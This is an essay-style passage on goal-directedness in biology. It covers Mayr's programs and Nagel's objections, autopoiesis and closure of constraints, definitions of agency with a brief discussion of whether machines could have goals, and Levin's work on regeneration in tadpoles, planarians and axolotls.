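Mayr called a program closed if its instructions are rigid and open if experience can modify them. A young cowbird has a closed program for recognizing its own species. It grows up in the nest of another species, yet it seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose has an open program and accepts the first suitable moving object as its parent. It inherits a readiness to learn whom to follow, rather than knowledge of what a goose looks like. Okasha reports that Mayr attributed most complex animal behaviour to open programs.

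Mayr denied that negative feedback was essential to having a goal. He thought the program started and directed the process, while feedback only helped the process reach its end more precisely. The snake's strike in Rosenblueth and colleagues' paper fits this view well, since the snake cannot correct the strike once it has begun. Homeostasis fits much less well, because without feedback there would be no tendency to return to a particular level. If the kidneys could not respond to the amount of water in the blood, for example, that amount would drift with every drink and every hot day.

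Mayr's definition therefore covers different cases from Flint's. The snake's strike is teleonomic, but it fails if the frog moves, so it converges on its target from very few conditions. The marble converges from anywhere in the bowl but is only teleomatic.

### Nagel's objections

Nagel thought Mayr's definition included too much. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks. The nervous system is built to produce this response, yet the kick doesn't seem to have a goal. Mayr could reply that the tap sets off a reflex that normally helps keep a standing person's knee from buckling. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the reflex is good for, not just on the existence of a program.

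The definition may also exclude too much. Mayr wanted to leave out processes that happen automatically by physical law but include the workings of a clock. Nagel pointed out that a clock is automatic too. It differs from a falling rock in that someone arranged its parts. The definition of "program" that Hennig quotes, "coded or prearranged information" that leads a process toward a given end, is broad enough to cover this. But this definition already mentions an end, so we cannot use it to find out whether a process has a goal unless we have some other way to recognize one.

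Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program that controls a process. People nevertheless judge reliably that a bird is building a nest, so he thought the judgment must rest on the bird's behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, for example, but people could recognize it long before they knew that. The reply answers Nagel's objection, but Mayr still needs evidence that the programs exist.

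### Is DNA a program?

Peluffo quotes Mayr as writing in 1982 that genetic programs control "all manifestations of development and life". Jacob was sometimes more cautious. In a 1979 television interview he said that human chromosomes contain the instructions for making a child, but that nobody yet knew the language of the program. He also rejected the idea that genes fix a person's whole life, and compared splitting intellectual performance into inherited and acquired shares to splitting Romeo's love of Juliet in the same way.

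One difficulty is that genes respond to events as well as cause them. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Jacob and Monod's work on this system led them to write of a program. Okasha argues that such sensitivity is hard to reconcile with Mayr's claim that the program initiates the process, since what genes do often depends on an external trigger.

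Calling the program "open" answers part of this criticism, because computer programs also respond to input, but it does not show why DNA should be the program and everything else the input. The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that we could just as well treat the cell as the program and DNA as data. Other critics whom Peluffo lists object that the metaphor leaves out the timing of development, the mechanical forces that shape tissues, or the environment.

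Wolpert's French flag is a simple example of the problem. The colour rule that every cell carries includes neither stripes nor their widths, so an observer who read only that rule could not predict the flag.

The metaphor may be easier to defend if "program" has its older meaning, a schedule for a planned series of events. Peluffo mentions a suggestion that Jacob and Monod meant the word this way, so that a genetic program would resemble the sequence of steps for launching a rocket. But something else has to carry out a schedule, and the schedule need not describe the result.

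### What an evolved mechanism can explain

We can keep much of Mayr's view if we replace "program" with "evolved mechanism" and say that a process is goal-directed if natural selection shaped a mechanism to produce its outcome. The causes still come before their effects, the salmon can still fail to reach its stream, and the marble still has no goal. But we no longer have to claim that the genome contains instructions for everything an organism does.

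But a program was also supposed to specify which outcome is the goal. An evolved mechanism has many effects, and it need not contain anything that identifies one of them as the goal. A heart, for example, moves blood and makes a noise. Selection favoured hearts because they move blood, so moving blood is the heart's function, but a function is not always a goal. Okasha observes that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have, because antlers are structures and not activities.

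The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that an activity can have a goal that differs from its function. His example was freshwater plankton, which follow the light up and down each day. Wright called constant light their goal, and thought the function of the movement was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but accepts that a goal and a function can be different things, though they usually occur together.

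How far the goal and the function differ here depends on how the plankton escape predators. If predators spend the day near the surface, light is only a cue to where the predators are. If predators hunt by sight, darkness itself protects the plankton, so selection has favoured reaching the dark as well as being safe, and the goal and the function are no longer clearly distinct.

The difference is clearer when a cue misleads an animal. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, mention insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car hoods, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection favoured laying eggs in water, but the mechanism responds to features that water shares with a car hood. The insect has reached its goal if the goal is what the mechanism responds to, but not if it is what selection favoured.

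Human goals are also a problem for Mayr's account, because people try to win games that have no direct connection with survival or reproduction, and selection cannot explain each such goal separately. Okasha suggests an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. This covers human action better than Mayr's programs do. It would cover development only if some state of a tadpole's genome represented the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that a brain represents a place.

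### Does "agency" add anything?

Some biologists go beyond the claim that organisms have evolved mechanisms. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that organisms have agency. They meant that a living system takes part in its own maintenance and functioning by regulating itself in response to its conditions. They thought agency would help explain development, inheritance and the origin of new traits, where they saw gaps in gene-focused explanations.

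DiFrisco and Gawne reply that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. The biological kind is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the cognitive kind depends on mental representations, which only some animals have. Sultan and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reaches through "adaptive" responses, and DiFrisco and Gawne object that "adaptive" is ambiguous. If it means that selection favoured the responses, agency is a new name for adaptation. If it means that the responses benefit the organism in some other sense, biologists need a way to test for that benefit.

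DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar objection about wound healing. Biologists can block a signalling molecule and see whether a wound still closes, but they cannot remove an organism's agency and leave the rest in place. They also cannot use agency to predict when healing will fail. DiFrisco and Gawne do not think that sensitivity to context requires a new kind of explanation either. A stem cell's fate depends on signals from the surrounding tissue, so biologists include those signals in the mechanism.

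Sultan thinks her critics misunderstood the proposal. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?*, she says that agency results from physical processes, that it implies no conscious desire or intention, and that researchers can verify it empirically. Her reply answers the charge of mysticism but leaves open which observation would distinguish agency from adaptation.

The science writer Philip Ball replies differently in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accusing DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that natural selection gives organisms their goals but does not explain how they pursue them. Selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not why a particular hare turns left, which depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. Similarly, nobody would try to explain vision by selection alone, without optics or neuroscience. Ball regards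 agency as a real property that arises from lower-level mechanisms, much as melting arises from the behaviour of molecules.

Ball is right that selection does not explain how a chase unfolds, but this is no objection to DiFrisco and Gawne, who assign that task to the study of mechanisms. The comparison with melting is more useful because it shows what a concept of agency must achieve to succeed. Physicists can measure a melting point and predict what will happen to a new sample. Quanta Magazine acknowledges that no comparable theory of agency exists yet, and quotes the researcher Henry Potter, who thinks the best way forward is to develop measures of the different dimensions of agency.

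With such measures, researchers could score several related species on how well they combine different kinds of information, then expose them to a problem their ancestors never met. Success alone would not settle the dispute, because selection can favour flexible mechanisms that also work in new conditions. But if the scores predicted success better than the species' known mechanisms and evolutionary history did, the concept of agency would be scientifically useful. DiFrisco and Gawne would have the better case if the scores added nothing to predictions from mechanisms and history, or if the animals kept making mistakes explained by the cues they evolved to follow, like the insects on the car hoods.

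## Autopoiesis and self-maintenance as the source of goals

Mayr traced an organism's goals to the history of its ancestors, but some biologists and philosophers trace them to what the organism is doing now. A living body constantly breaks down, and it lasts only because its own activity rebuilds it. On this view, a system has goals of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence. A thermostat lasts whether or not the room is warm, so the target temperature matters only to the people who set it.

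Self-maintenance offers a way to choose among a system's many effects. A heart's pumping, unlike its noise, helps maintain the body that in turn maintains the heart. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions by this circular dependence instead of by evolutionary history. If a feedback circuit in a cell holds two quantities steady, and the cell needs only one of them to survive, the same test might identify that one as the goal.

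### A network that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making". *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products take part in that network and make it a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the enzymes that speed up those reactions and the membrane that encloses them.

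A ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, is not autopoietic because it does not build itself. Other ribosomes make its protein parts. A mule is autopoietic even though it is sterile, because the definition does not require reproduction. Varela and colleagues argued that a unit has to exist before it can reproduce.

Maturana and Varela did not at first think autopoiesis gave living things purposes. Decades later Varela came to think it did, but researchers who build on autopoiesis still disagree about this. *Living systems* compares two closely related schools that take different positions.

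### The 1974 simulation

Varela and colleagues also simulated a very simple autopoietic system on a grid. At the start, particles of "substrate" fill every square except for one or more that hold a "catalyst". The program then repeats four operations:

1. Particles move at random. Substrate can move only into empty squares, while catalysts and loose links can push it aside.
2. If two neighbouring substrate particles are next to a catalyst, they combine into one link, which leaves an empty square.
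3. Each link has a small, fixed chance of disintegrating.
4. Links that come next to each other can bond into a chain. Each link bonds to at most two others, and bonded links cannot move.

Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and loose links can't. If a chain happens to close around a catalyst, substrate still gets in, and the links that the catalyst makes from it stay inside. When a link in the chain disintegrates, one of these loose links may drift into the gap and bond there, repairing the chain.

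These repairs are slow, so the wall must not break too often. An enclosure with any space inside needs about ten links. If each has a 1 percent chance of disintegrating per step, the wall loses a link about every ten steps. Varela and colleagues reported that enclosures were viable only if this chance was below about 1 percent. A longer wall breaks more often, which limits how large an enclosure can be.

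In 1997 McMullin and Varela reported that the published rules were incomplete. While rebuilding the model, they found an essential missing rule in unpublished source code for an early version. The rule stops loose links from bonding while they are next to a chain. Without it, the links inside an enclosure tend to bond to one another, and then they can't move to a gap. The new model, which included this rule, produced enclosures that formed spontaneously and persisted.

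The original result was therefore real, but other researchers could not have reproduced it from the paper. The missing rule shows how much the definition leaves open. The catalyst makes links with or without this rule, but without it too few stay loose to repair the wall.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis does not explain how an organism's circular organization differs from other natural cycles. The water cycle, for instance, is also circular, but nobody thinks it is alive.

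Their answer starts from the idea of a constraint. Something is a constraint on a process if, over a given period, it affects how the process goes but its own relevant features are not changed by the process. Blood vessels, for example, direct oxygen to the body's cells, and their layout stays the same during each delivery, although it may change over months.

A constraint depends on another if the other controls a process that makes or repairs it. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on, and helps maintain, others in the set.

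Ribosomes and RNA polymerase in a bacterium are a small example. Ribosomes join amino acids into proteins, including RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. RNA polymerase makes the RNA that forms the core of new ribosomes. Both are constraints because each greatly speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact. But both eventually wear out, and the cell needs each one to make new copies of the other. A bacterium that lost all its ribosomes could not recover, however much food it had.

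The reaction uses up the amino acids, so they are part of the flow of material that makes the cell an open system, rather than constraints. Bertalanffy's vessel is also open, but it lacks closure because the water flowing through its drain does not repair the drain.

### The limits of a glider

A real cell has too many constraints for anyone to calculate exactly what it can survive. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has therefore studied a much simpler self-maintaining pattern in the Game of Life, beginning with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The game, which the mathematician John Conway invented, is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off.

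A glider is a pattern of five squares that are on:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps, the glider's shape reappears one square further along a diagonal, although the squares themselves don't move. The glider lasts only because each arrangement produces the next.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul use the glider to study viability constraints, the limits within which an individual can survive. Researchers usually impose these limits from outside, for example by deciding that a simulated animal dies when its energy reaches zero. Beer and colleagues instead derive them from how the glider regenerates itself.

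We can work out a few of these limits by hand. If the square diagonally beyond the top left corner of the drawing is also on, it turns off at the next step because none of its neighbours are on, and the glider continues as before. But switching off any one of the glider's own five squares destroys it. Without the top one, for instance, the pattern turns into a ring of six squares after three steps and never changes again. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) extends the analysis from single steps to whole histories and derives every possible "life" of a glider on small enough grids.

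The glider shows that a system can maintain itself with almost no convergence. It remakes itself at every step, yet in the arrangement shown it can't recover from losing a single square. It also does nothing to stay within its limits, and will move into an obstacle that destroys it.

### Sensing the drift toward breakdown

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone cannot explain why some conditions are better for an organism than others. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a bacterium with enough food for a day and one with enough for a minute are equally autopoietic. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement called adaptivity, which means that the system must be able to detect that it is heading toward breakdown and act to reverse the trend. The enclosures in the 1974 simulation are not adaptive, because the catalyst does not make links any faster when the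 wall has a gap.

Flint's definition leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the target set contains every state in which an organism is alive. Dead organisms do not come back to life, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. Staying alive is then not optimization, just as a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle is not. Convergence requires a smaller target set within the living states, such as being well fed, to which the organism returns when it gets hungry.

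Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), include adaptivity in a definition of agency with three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system sets itself apart from its surroundings by maintaining itself, so an observer does not have to decide where it ends.
- **Asymmetry:** the system changes the terms of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** it does so according to a standard that comes from its own need to keep going.

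Asymmetry was the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered whether an agent must supply the energy for its actions, but the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird's flight. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but these would barely distinguish a person diving off a cliff from one falling off it. They decided that an agent must alter the conditions of the interaction, as the diver does by jumping and the bird does by adjusting its wings.

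A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's body but meets none of the patient's own standards, so it is not an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

Mistakes are harder to classify. The definition requires an agent's changes to the interaction to help maintain it, but the bacteria in Lee and McShea's experiment swam toward a chemical they could not eat. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama address such cases by arguing that each part of an organism has a job because the other parts rely on it. On this account, the bacterium's swimming counts as a failure because the rest of the cell relies on it to find food. This explains the mistake without referring to the bacterium's ancestors.

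### Four verdicts

| | Does it converge? | Does it maintain itself? | Does it have goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a thermostat | Yes | No: people build and repair it | No |
| Candle flame | Yes, after small disturbances | Partly: its heat melts the wax it burns | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes: it swims toward food, for example |
| Tree | Yes, very robustly | Yes | Yes: it closes its leaf pores when short of water, for example |

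A pure convergence test includes all four and distinguishes them only by degree. The self-maintenance view excludes the thermostat altogether, however accurately it regulates temperature. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative because their designers chose them. Barandiaran and colleagues regard being alive as sufficient for agency, so the tree qualifies.

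### Flames and storms

Like a candle flame, a hurricane helps to keep itself going. It draws in moist air, and the heat released when the moisture condenses makes the air rise and draws in more. Mossio and Bich (2017) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that closure gives organisms a purpose, but they consider it controversial whether systems like these have a simpler form of self-determination.

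Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, distinguish organisms from flames by their history, since a flame can appear spontaneously while an organism comes from an earlier organism. This is true of organisms today, but the first ones must have arisen from something that was not alive. The distinction also brings back the appeal to ancestry that the self-maintenance view could otherwise avoid.

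A better distinction, from Barandiaran and Rama, is that organisms make their own parts, whereas simple self-sustaining systems such as whirlpools do not. A flame does not make its wick, and a hurricane does not make the sea. They also don't seem to meet Di Paolo's requirement, since a flame running out of wax does nothing to find more. These are good reasons to deny that flames are agents, but they suggest that self-maintenance comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which goals begin.

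### Dying to reproduce

Male *Antechinus*, marsupials that die from mating, are a more serious problem for the view that an animal's goals come from its need to keep itself going. On that view, such mating should count as a failure. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, acknowledge that self-sacrifice is not a survival goal for the individual, and suggest that it might serve the survival of a colony. That does not explain the behavior of male *Antechinus*, which are not protecting a colony.

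Defenders of the self-maintenance view could treat parents and offspring as one system that maintains itself across generations. The purpose of a male's frantic mating would then belong to the lineage, not to the male. Natural selection explains the behaviour more simply, because males that mated this way left more offspring. Self-maintenance is therefore unlikely to be the source of every biological goal.

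### Is survival just another target?

Someone who prefers a convergence test can object that survival is only one more target set. They can point out that the limits of a marble's basin also follow from physics, without anyone choosing them, and ask why staying alive should be a goal if staying in the bowl is not.

The best reply is that an organism no longer exists once it is outside its limits, whereas a marble that leaves the bowl is still a marble. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". This makes the limits of survival special, because the system exists only within them. But the glider has such limits too, and it hardly seems to be trying to survive. The argument therefore requires adaptivity as well as self-maintenance, and adaptivity looks much like Nagel's persistence and plasticity.

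Fulda makes the related criticism that closure describes the physical organization that makes an agent possible but does not explain what the agent does. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if it jumps right. The goal of catching the gazelle explains this pattern, but how the cheetah's cells maintain one another does not. Fulda proposes identifying agents by their persistence and plasticity, and using closure to explain how they are physically possible. This division is sensible, but it means that closure no longer defines goals by itself.

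### Could a machine have goals of its own?

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own, for several reasons. An AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself, or make its own hardware. An organism's functions also depend on the particular materials it is made of, whereas software is independent of the hardware it runs on. Finally, it would be unclear whether the machine or its creator should judge if the machine's actions had succeeded. They argue that when a machine seems to be an agent, it reflects the agency of the people who made it.

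The argument from self-maintenance is the strongest. As Montévil and Mossio note, a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. A robot that returns to its charger keeps itself running, but its parts would last without the charge. If it did maintain its own parts, its survival would give it a standard of success, so asking who should judge its success adds little.

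The best reply comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, whose description of agency Soto and Sonnenschein quote with approval. They hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes that maintain one another could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea for habits, which strengthen the nerve connections and muscles that support them. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think a set of interdependent habits can have its own standards.

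If they are right, a machine with its own goals would need some organization that its activity sustains and that would otherwise fall apart, but it would not need a metabolism. This reply shows that Soto and Sonnenschein's conclusion does not follow from the definition they use, but it gives no example of such a machine. Mossio and Bich also consider closure outside biology highly unlikely.

A machine without goals of its own could still be dangerous. Soto and Sonnenschein warn that AI might have harmful consequences. They would hold its designers and users responsible for those consequences, and they support regulating AI.

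## Regeneration and whether cells pursue a target anatomy

In theories of self-maintenance, goals belong to whole organisms. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, also attributes goals to groups of cells within an organism. When a salamander loses a leg, for example, cells at the wound build a new one and stop when it is complete. Levin thinks the tissue stores a target anatomy, and that its cells act to reduce the difference between this target and the body's current shape. Other biologists explain regeneration by chemical signals and by information each cell retains about its position, without assuming any record of the whole leg.

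### Levin's account

Levin calls the stored target the "target morphology". In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he describes it as the set point for anatomical homeostasis. On this view, an amputation is a deviation from the set point, like a fall in body temperature, and regrowth corrects it.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. They think it comes in degrees, the lowest of which requires only Nagel's two properties, persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat has some intelligence but a piece of granite has none. Tissues can have more than a thermostat because they also store and use information. Levin and Resnik list a flatworm's stored pattern for future repairs as a mental representation, though they do not claim that the tissue is conscious.

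By their practical test, a system has a goal if the tools of control theory or behavioural science help us predict and control it. They accept that chemistry underlies every case, but compare explaining tissues by chemistry alone to explaining software by the physics of electric currents.

Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells than normal, yet their kidney tubules have the normal width because fewer cells form the wall. If the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself to make the tube. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin treats this as an example of reaching the same anatomical goal by a different mechanism.

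*Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* (2025) mentions a less mentalistic explanation from the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner, who think this flexibility is hard-wired into how organs are built. The review also says Levin thinks cell groups have a primitive consciousness, but the passage it quotes refers only to "basal cognition". Neither explanation is complete until someone shows how the cells keep the width constant.

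### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin tested whether the organs of a developing face follow fixed routes. They injected RNA into one cell of each two-celled frog embryo, causing malformations on one side of the tadpole's face. They then tracked 32 landmarks on the tadpoles' heads, according to Tufts University's announcement, *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012).

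One set of pictures shows a deformed jaw and a misplaced right eye during the first few weeks. Between four and six months, the jaw has its normal U shape and the eye has moved level with the left one. Jaws and gill arches recovered best. Eyes and noses improved too, but did not always reach their normal shape and position.

Organs in badly malformed tadpoles made large movements that normal development does not include. These results are good evidence of convergence, because if each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an eye that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place. To explain the results, Vandenberg and colleagues proposed that each organ exchanges signals with a reference point, perhaps the brain, and that these signals convey the organ's distance and angle from it.

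In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, from a different laboratory at the same Tufts research centre, tested whether tadpoles could also recover from other disturbances. They injected some embryos with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation and exposed others to ethanol or one of two drugs (thioridazine or ICI 118,551), then examined the facial cartilage at two stages before metamorphosis.

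| Treatment | Defects counted | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severe | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| Injection that hinders cartilage | All noticeable defects | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Thioridazine also displaced the nostrils. Their average angle from the midline differed from normal by more than 10 degrees at first, but by less than 3 degrees later. Some tadpoles corrected one eye much better than the other.

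Tadpoles exposed to ICI 118,551 did not rebuild missing cartilage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape existing cartilage but cannot make a missing piece from nothing. Levin's view is compatible with this result, because he and Resnik allow an agent to have a goal it cannot reach. They say, for instance, that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries. But if failing to reach a target is not evidence against it, we need some other way to find out whether the target exists.

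The evidence from drug treatment is mixed. A drug that increases dopamine signalling prevented tadpoles from correcting their nostrils but not their eyes, so the face does not seem to have a single correction process. The drug also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles with normal faces. This suggests that correction and ordinary maintenance share a mechanism, as we would expect if anatomy is under homeostatic control. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) notes that the earlier work did not establish how the animals detect a defect and start to remodel it.

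### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

Levin's main evidence for a stored target comes from planarian flatworms. In an introduction to these animals, Grohme, Vila-Farré and colleagues attribute the worms' regeneration to abundant adult stem cells that can form many types of tissue. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the trunk normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back.

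In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) disturbed this process by interfering with electrical communication between cells. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells can influence each other's voltage through connecting channels called gap junctions. Durant and colleagues kept trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks these channels, and then moved them to plain water. Octanol leaves a worm's tissues within about a day.

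Three weeks after the cut, 25 percent of the worms had two heads, one at each end. About 3 percent had no eyes and an irregular shape, and the other 72 percent looked normal. Durant and colleagues then cut the worms again in plain water. All 100 of the two-headed worms they recut grew two heads again. Of the 155 normal-looking worms they recut, 23 percent grew two heads, even when the octanol treatment had ended weeks before.

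The normal-looking worms had therefore changed in some hidden way, and Durant and colleagues called them "cryptic". Their tails had the usual distribution of stem cells and normal activity in the head and tail genes that the experimenters checked. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tails of cryptic worms that later grew two heads resembled heads electrically, with cells less negative inside than those of a normal tail.

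To test whether voltage affects the outcome, Durant and colleagues recut two-headed worms and gave them a drug that makes the inside of cells more negative. Of 102 worms, 34 percent grew back with one head, and they kept growing one head through at least four further rounds of cutting. All 102 controls remained two-headed. This experiment is much better evidence than the dye alone because it shows that changing the voltage can cause a lasting change in the outcome.

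The experiment does not show that the voltage pattern is the memory. The dye revealed only the outermost layers of cells, and much of the unusual region was probably in the tail tip that the experimenters removed at the next cut, so the remaining trunk must contain something that leads to a second head. Gap junctions also carry small molecules, so octanol may have disturbed chemical signals as well as electrical ones.

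The memory is something other than a change in the genes. In Flint's terms, a planarian is more retargetable than a tree, because a few days of treatment can give a planarian a new anatomy that it then rebuilds each time it regenerates.

### Wnt signals and the choice between head and tail

Chemical signals also determine which end of a planarian becomes the head. Cells release signalling proteins called Wnts, which act through another protein, β-catenin. Wnt activity is high near the tail and low near the head. At a wound facing forward, cells make an inhibitor that reduces Wnt activity, and a head forms. Wnt activity stays high at a wound facing backward, where a tail forms. If experimenters stop the worm from making β-catenin, it grows a head at the back too.

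This mechanism resembles Wolpert's positional information, since cells respond to a local signal and need no record of the whole worm. But Durant and colleagues object that Wnt-based models did not explain why worms stay two-headed through repeated cutting, or how a change in voltage could reverse this.

They also point out that the drug they used to restore one-headedness can prevent extra heads in worms with too little β-catenin. Voltage therefore does not seem to work only by changing β-catenin. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that the drug can make ordinary worms regenerate with no head, so it might simply stop heads from forming. But that would not explain why the restored worms kept growing exactly one head after each later cut.

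*Formation and Spontaneous Long-Term Repatterning of Headless Planarian Flatworms* provides further evidence. It describes worms that regenerated without heads because researchers had blocked another signalling pathway, ERK. Between 4 and 18 weeks after the injury, the worms remodelled themselves and regained one head through Wnt and β-catenin signalling, without being cut again. This looks like a delayed correction toward a target. But if the worms were cut or divided before they had recovered, their head and tail ends could swap, so any target they had kept did not reliably record which end was which.

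### How a switch could remember two heads

A circuit is bistable if it has two stable states and stays in either until something pushes it past a threshold. The self-stimulating protein in the discussion of open systems was bistable, with stable levels at 0 and 4 units and a threshold at 1.

Suppose a planarian's trunk contains a circuit like this, and a wound at the back grows a tail when the level is 0 and a head when it is 4. Octanol temporarily raises the level to 2. After the octanol washes out, the level rises to 4 and stays there, so the worm grows two heads whenever someone cuts it. If a drug later lowers the level to 0.5, the level then falls to 0 on its own, and the worm grows one head again when cut.

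This switch stores only one of two values. It contains no description of eyes or a brain, because the mechanism that builds a normal head supplies those. New cells would also have to adopt the state of their neighbours, or growth would dilute the memory. A cell's voltage could be such a switch, because the modelling study *Bioelectric memory* (2015) found that some combinations of ion channels give a cell two stable voltages.

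Explaining the cryptic worms, however, requires a third stable state. Untreated worms always grow one head, two-headed worms always grow two, and cryptic worms grow two about a quarter of the time. The cryptic condition lasts for weeks, whereas a circuit balanced exactly at the threshold would soon move to one side or the other. The third state may be close enough to the threshold for a cut to sometimes push the circuit over it. Durant and colleagues call the switch both "bistable" and "multistable", and the second term fits their results better.

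Their own model does not require a stored picture either. In it, a signal travelling from the front of the worm to the back normally keeps chance from affecting the outcome. Octanol disrupts that signal, so some worms grow a second head. This memory is spread across the body, but it could consist entirely of cells responding to a signal.

### Positional memory in the axolotl limb

Biologists know more about the memory that helps axolotls, a type of salamander, regrow their legs. *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration* (Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues, 2025) examines how cells retain the difference between the limb's two edges, which correspond to the thumb and little-finger sides of a human arm.

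Cells on the little-finger side keep making a small amount of Hand2, a protein that controls other genes. After an amputation, regeneration proceeds in four steps:

1. The amount of Hand2 rises about sixfold.
2. Some of these cells start to release a signal called Shh.
3. Shh makes nearby cells produce more Hand2, and works together with Fgf8, a signal from the thumb side, to drive the growth of the limb.
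4. When the limb is complete, Shh production stops but a little Hand2 remains, ready for another amputation.

Otsuki and colleagues then changed the memory. They moved thumb-side cells to the little-finger side, where the cells kept their original identity for two weeks. After an amputation, the moved cells that joined the regrowing tissue switched to a little-finger identity, while those left in the stump did not. Some of the switched cells released Shh after a second amputation, so the change had lasted. A drug that blocks Shh signalling prevented the switch.

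The experimenters could also switch cells without moving them. A brief dose of a drug that activates the Shh pathway made thumb-side cells in a regrowing limb produce Hand2. The cells' descendants still produced it after the limb had regrown and the experimenters had amputated it again. The drug did not have this effect in an uninjured limb.

Little-finger cells did not make the reverse switch. When Otsuki and colleagues moved them to the thumb side, the cells kept their identity and the limbs regrew with an abnormal pattern. The feedback loop between Hand2 and Shh explains why. A short pulse of Shh can start the loop, but cells cannot easily leave it once it is established. However, Shh is absent between injuries, so the loop does not fully explain what keeps Hand2 active then.

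The switch was also incomplete. The moved cells reduced the activity of about 60 percent of the genes typical of the thumb side but increased the activity of only 22.5 percent of those typical of the little-finger side. Even so, they had changed enough to send the signal for a different part of the limb.

This local mechanism can also predict abnormal anatomies. If experimenters graft little-finger skin onto a thumb-side wound with a good nerve supply, the contact between the two kinds of tissue can produce an extra limb. In one test, all eight thumb-side grafts with high levels of Hand2 produced an extra limb, and none of the eight with low levels did. A limb made of two little-finger halves does not regenerate. *The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026), a commentary on related work, similarly attributes regeneration to communication between cells with different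 positional memories.

### A stored anatomy or a local state?

Both accounts accept that tissues converge on an anatomy and that a stored state affects which one, but they disagree about what that state represents. On Levin's view, it represents the anatomy to build, and cells compare their present arrangement with it. On the local view, it might record only a position, such as "little-finger side", or an instruction, such as "grow a head here", and an anatomy results when many cells act on such information.

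Part of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. The antithetic controller, for instance, had a set point but stored no symbol for it. If a state counts as a representation whenever it fixes the outcome of a self-correcting process, the planarian's memory may qualify. But if parts of the state must correspond to parts of the body, the two-headed worms are much weaker evidence, because they show that worms store something about the number of heads, not that they store the shape of a worm.

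Misplaced eyes are easier to explain by local rules than by a target anatomy. After a planarian loses part of its body, the chemical signals that mark positions shift to fit what remains, and its old eyes can end up in the wrong place. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* reports that these eyes still attract the cells that maintain them and compete for those cells with correctly placed eyes. If the worm were comparing its whole body with a target, we might expect it to stop maintaining the misplaced eyes.

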